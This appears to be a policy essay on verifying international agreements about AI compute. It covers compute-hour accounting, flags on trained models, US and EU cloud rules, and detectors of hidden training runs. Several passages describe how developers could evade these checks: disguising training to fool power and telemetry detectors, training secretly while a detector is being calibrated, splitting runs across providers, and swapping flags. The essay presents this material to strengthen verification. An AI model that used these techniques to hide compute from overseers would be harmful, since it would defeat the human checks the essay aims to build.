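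*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this method compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier test it, and then shows that too few unexplained hours remain for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests building the register from certificates, one for each piece of work, to which software attaches the GPU-hours used. A verifier who knows the total GPU-hours can then tell whether the operator has withheld any certificates.

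The idle row needs as much attention as the training row. Its nine million hours could supply about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so an operator that falsely reported the chips as idle could train a fairly large model.

The larger the account, the stricter the check must be, so a method that suits one data centre may be too weak for a country. In this data centre, a hidden run of 10^26 operations would take up 80% of the year's hours. In a country with a million such chips, the same run would take up 0.8%, so the authorities would have to explain more than 99% of all hours to rule it out.

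### Flagging a trained model

Proportionality works for enriched uranium because the operator can put the flag on particular cylinders and sell the rest without conditions. If a developer uses 70 million compute hours to train a model, and 21 million of them are flagged, the model can't be divided in the same way. Training repeatedly adjusts the same set of weights, the numbers that make up the model, so the flagged hours don't correspond to any particular 30% of them. A ban on military use would have to cover the whole model or none of it.

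A plant that ships flagged uranium no longer has it, but a developer can easily copy a model, and every copy depends on all 21 million flagged hours. The flags on models therefore need a register separate from the account of hours. These flags would also be hard to end, since nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

Governments could use an all-or-nothing rule, under which any flagged hour flags the whole model, or they could set a threshold. The table compares the all-or-nothing rule with two thresholds, one third of the model's hours and a fixed 7 million flagged hours (about 10^25 operations).

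| Training run | Flagged hours | All hours | Any flagged hour | More than one third | More than 7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, briefly tested on flagged chips | 0.1 million | 70 million | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Large model, 30% flagged | 21 million | 70 million | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Small model, half flagged | 2 million | 4 million | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |

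The all-or-nothing rule is the hardest to evade, and the United States applies a similar rule to tritium production, requiring the whole fuel load to be unflagged. But under this rule, even a short test on flagged chips would put the supplier's conditions on a model to which the supplier had contributed almost nothing. Developers would then avoid flagged chips, as some utilities avoid flagged uranium.

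The one-third rule has a precedent. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for it as a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For flags, however, a share is easy to dilute. A model with 30 million flagged hours out of 70 million is above one-third, at 43%, but adding 25 million unflagged hours would bring it down to 32%. A fixed threshold avoids this and is the better choice for conditions on powerful models. The small model in the last row would fall below the threshold, which is acceptable if the supplier is worried only about large ones.

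A fixed threshold works only if someone adds up the flagged hours over a model's whole history. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that secure processors attach a receipt to each intermediate result, recording the computation used to produce it. Adding up the receipts from the start of training gives the final model's total. According to the paper, this requires detailed tracking to avoid double counting. If a developer trains a model for 50 million hours, makes two copies and trains each for another 10 million, each finished model's total is 60 million hours. The data centres supplied only 70 million hours in all, so adding the two models' totals would overstate the hours supplied by 50 million.

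The rule should also cover data that one model generates for training another. Otherwise a developer could use flagged hours to write training text, record those hours as ordinary requests, and train a new model on that text with unflagged hours. Uranium agreements solved a similar problem by extending conditions to plutonium produced using the supplied material.

### How an exchange could free a barred run

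Suppose a supplier's condition forbids training runs of 10^26 operations or more. A company in Malaysia has 10,000 flagged H100s in one fast cluster. Another company uses 10,000 unflagged H100s, spread over 50 small sites in Japan, to answer users' requests. The two companies exchange flags on 70 million compute hours.

| | Malaysian cluster | Japanese sites | Total flagged hours |
|---|---|---|---|
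| Flag before | Flagged | Unflagged | 70 million |
| Work allowed before | Anything below 10^26 operations | Anything, but the sites are too scattered for a large run | |
| Flag after | Unflagged | Flagged | 70 million |
| Work after | A training run of 10^26 operations | Users' requests, as before | |

The supplier still has 70 million flagged hours, all in permitted work. Yet the barred run takes place on the chips the supplier sold. The exchange succeeds because both lots are H100 hours, although only the Malaysian ones are fit for large-scale training. A rule that compared hours by grade as well as chip type would block the exchange.

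Even a strict rule on exchanges doesn't answer the displacement argument from the uranium trade. A developer that owns an unflagged cluster can rent flagged hours for its chatbot and use its own chips for training, without exchanging any flags. Chinese developers may soon do something similar. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that they may train models at home and run them on rented chips overseas. An account of the overseas hours would record only permitted work.

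A uranium exchange applies to material that still exists, but a company could exchange flags on compute hours it has already used, when it knows what the work was. With pool accounting, which keeps only a running total for each flag, a cloud provider could do this by waiting until the end of the month to choose the flag for each job. Governments should therefore require companies to assign the flag before the work starts.

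A simpler solution is to give every hour the flag of the chip that produces it. A cloud provider's scheduling software can record which chips ran each job, so hours can stay linked to specific chips, which isn't possible for uranium atoms and the mine they came from. Providers would still need an exception for moving a job when a chip fails. The exception could cover only moves between chips of the same model and grade, at the same site, with the same limits on the work they may do.

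### What governments already collect

Cloud providers already measure the hours they rent out so they can bill for them. An invoice is useful evidence because it comes from someone other than the user. If a developer also had to declare its hours, officials could compare its declaration with the invoice, much as nuclear accountants compare the shipper's report with the receiver's.

Resale makes compute hours harder to account for. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, including Malaysia. When the seller, the data centre and the user are in three different countries, each government may see only part of the chain. A developer can also split a run between providers to stay under a reporting threshold. If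 ten providers each supply 7 million hours of a 70-million-hour run, each sees only a tenth of it. To add up the total, they would need a shared identifier for the customer, and preferably for the run.

#### American rules on cloud customers

In 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that cloud providers identify their foreign customers. Its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* includes requirements for foreign resellers and a section on reporting large training runs. Providers would notify the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when they knew of a transaction that could let a foreign user train a large model for malicious purposes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025. It would have identified customers and suspicious runs, but officials could not have used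 the notices to calculate total compute hours.

The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse but not require them to, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports may help investigators, but they can't support an account of compute hours, because a missing report could mean either that there was no misuse or that the provider chose not to report it.

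BIS requires more for chips sent to China itself. It changed its licensing policy for certain chips in January 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters have to list the intended remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or who have parent companies there. The list gives the names needed for an account but not the compute hours.

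#### The remote-access rule

For years, renting out a chip did not count as exporting it. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company chips that Nvidia could not have shipped to it.

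The November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), partly closed this gap. It requires a licence for exports to data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The owner or operator also needs a licence if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts, but not chatbots. The overseas work that SemiAnalysis expects would therefore need a licence if it were large enough.

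Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold of 12 million points applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that work as one. The threshold limits capacity, so it can treat a small number of hours more strictly than a large one.

| Rental | Capacity (points) | Hours | Operations at 40% utilisation | Above the threshold |
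|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 H100s for a year | 11.9 million | 6.6 million | 9.4 × 10^24 | No |
| 10,000 H100s for a day | 158 million | 240,000 | 3.4 × 10^23 | Yes |

A capacity limit is still a sensible place to start. Officials can check it against a list of chips and contracts without metering anything, and a customer with 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But a customer could get around the limit by renting just under it at each of many unlinked sites. Training one model across those sites would probably link them, but answering requests separately at each site might not. An account of hours by customer would show the total in both cases.

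Congress is also considering a firmer legal basis. The House has passed a bill that would bring remote access under the main export control law (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

#### Training compute in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold for each model. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or about 7 million hours on the chip in the conversion above. The count is cumulative and includes fine-tuning before release and the generation of synthetic training data. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The model's technical documentation must also state the computing resources and time used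 for training.

These duties apply to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the chips are. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept estimates based on the number of chips, their peak speed, the duration and the utilisation, which is the conversion formula in reverse. They allow an error of 30%. For a run of 70 million hours, that is 21 million hours, three times what a run at the EU threshold needs. This is precise enough to decide which models need closer attention, but too imprecise to balance the accounts. The figure also comes only from the developer, because the Act requires no matching report from the cloud provider.

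### Checking what the hours were used for

An invoice can show that a customer had 1,000 chips for a week, but not whether the customer used them to train a model or answer requests. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the developer keep a transcript of each training run and give the verifier only its hashes, short codes that would change if anyone altered the transcript. The verifier can later check the transcript without seeing the raw training data. Most tests since then have looked for physical signs of training.

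#### Built-in counters

Nvidia's chips continuously report readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. A classifier trained on these records identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training.

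They also spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier. Detection averaged about 92% on disguises the classifier had not seen, including attacks designed around it, but fell to 43% against the hardest one. The method also depends on genuine readings. A cloud customer can't change them, but the chip's owner could replay old ones unless the hardware prevented it. These counters therefore suit a provider watching its customers better than a government watching a provider.

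#### An outside probe

Inspectors can avoid the problem of false readings by using their own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97% accuracy on models not in its training data.

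Another 680 recordings covered four disguises. A classifier trained on three of them detected the fourth at least 99% of the time in all but one case. The exception was diluted low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of added weights and mixes this training with ordinary requests. The classifier detected it 48–88% of the time, and an extra test for the brief power dip at each weight update raised this to at least 98%. Low-rank adaptation is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and limits what the developer can change, so the lower detection rate matters less for a ban on large runs than for a ban on adapting existing models.

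All four disguises slowed training, by between 28% and 69%. At those rates, a run that would normally take 70 million hours would take between about 97 million and 226 million. The detector and the account therefore support each other, because a developer that works harder to fool the probe has more hours to explain.

The detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) learned only the work that the operator had declared, rather than what training looks like, and raised an alarm at anything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the short segments that contained training. It also caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds.

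The weak point is the recording of declared work that the detector learns from. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the detector raised an alarm during almost all idle time, so the error was obvious. But an operator that secretly trains a model during the recording can make the detector miss hidden training later. The detector's alarm threshold came from 340 segments, and adding 18 segments of training made it miss one kind of hidden run entirely, without any extra false alarms. An inspector should therefore control what runs during the recording, as a nuclear inspector would want to calibrate the scales. The model in these tests also had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted its disguise to the detector.

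#### One meter for a whole building

Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking, but a meter on the building's power supply might detect training instead. Training on many chips at once makes their power use rise and fall together, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested the idea on simulated power data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. With at least two meter readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

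Of the eight disguises tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step defeated the method. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise required 93–267% more computation to reach the same result. The main limit is that none of the data came from a real building. The meter also detects a rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm would set it off, and training without a steady rhythm might not.

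#### Traffic and re-running

A verifier can also compare declared jobs with the data that entered and left a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all of this traffic. The operator would have to show, on request, that its declared jobs account for it.

Re-running a sample of jobs is the most direct test of a log. If a hidden run of 70 million hours makes up 0.8% of a country's log, the sampling formula from the chip ledger gives about 375 random checks a 95% chance of hitting it. But checking a training job may require a whole cluster for a while, rather than one chip for an hour.

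Two honest runs of the same model can also give slightly different results. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies this variation to spot answers that carry stolen model weights. It presents two ways to estimate how much variation is normal and tests its approach on models of 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. A verifier would need similar estimates for larger models before treating a mismatch as evidence of cheating.

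### Privacy and feasibility

Cloud customers have good reason to worry about the recordings, because an inspector's probe could be used for industrial espionage. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, and others that reconstructed users' text.

The best way to limit what the recordings reveal is to record less. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256, and the proposed building meter needs only two readings a second. Slower recordings should reveal less, though an inspectorate ought to test this before promising it to operators. Inspectors could also keep the recordings on site and report only alarms. For re-running workloads, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using a data centre that all sides trust not to leak.

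Companies may also object to reporting customers' hours to a foreign government. The arrangement suggested for chip records would work here too, with the national totals also divided by type of work. Under Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, exporters may not "self-blind" to avoid licence requirements, so a provider can't avoid the issue by choosing not to check.

False alarms are the largest practical obstacle. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, which is excellent for a single chip, but at the same rate 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 a day. A building meter would raise far fewer, so inspectors could use it for routine monitoring and examine individual chips only after an alarm. This depends on the simulated results holding up in a real data centre, so testing them there is the most useful next experiment.

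Cost is harder to judge. Shavit expected the running costs of checking transcripts to grow in proportion to the computing power covered, with each saved copy of a model's weights taking up terabytes. Inspectors would add to the cost, and seven of the eight proposals for AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) include on-site inspectors. Companies can also lose business when the cloud trade is restricted. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That figure reflects the effect of a licence requirement, and an account that only recorded hours should cost much less.

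None of these checks covers undeclared chips. The proposal to fingerprint traffic explicitly excludes them, and the hours account starts from the number of chips on the ledger. Ten thousand missing H100s could produce 87.6 million hours a year, enough for a run of 10^26 operations. If the estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips is right, and those chips perform like H100s, they could supply about 56 such runs a year, none of which would appear in the account.
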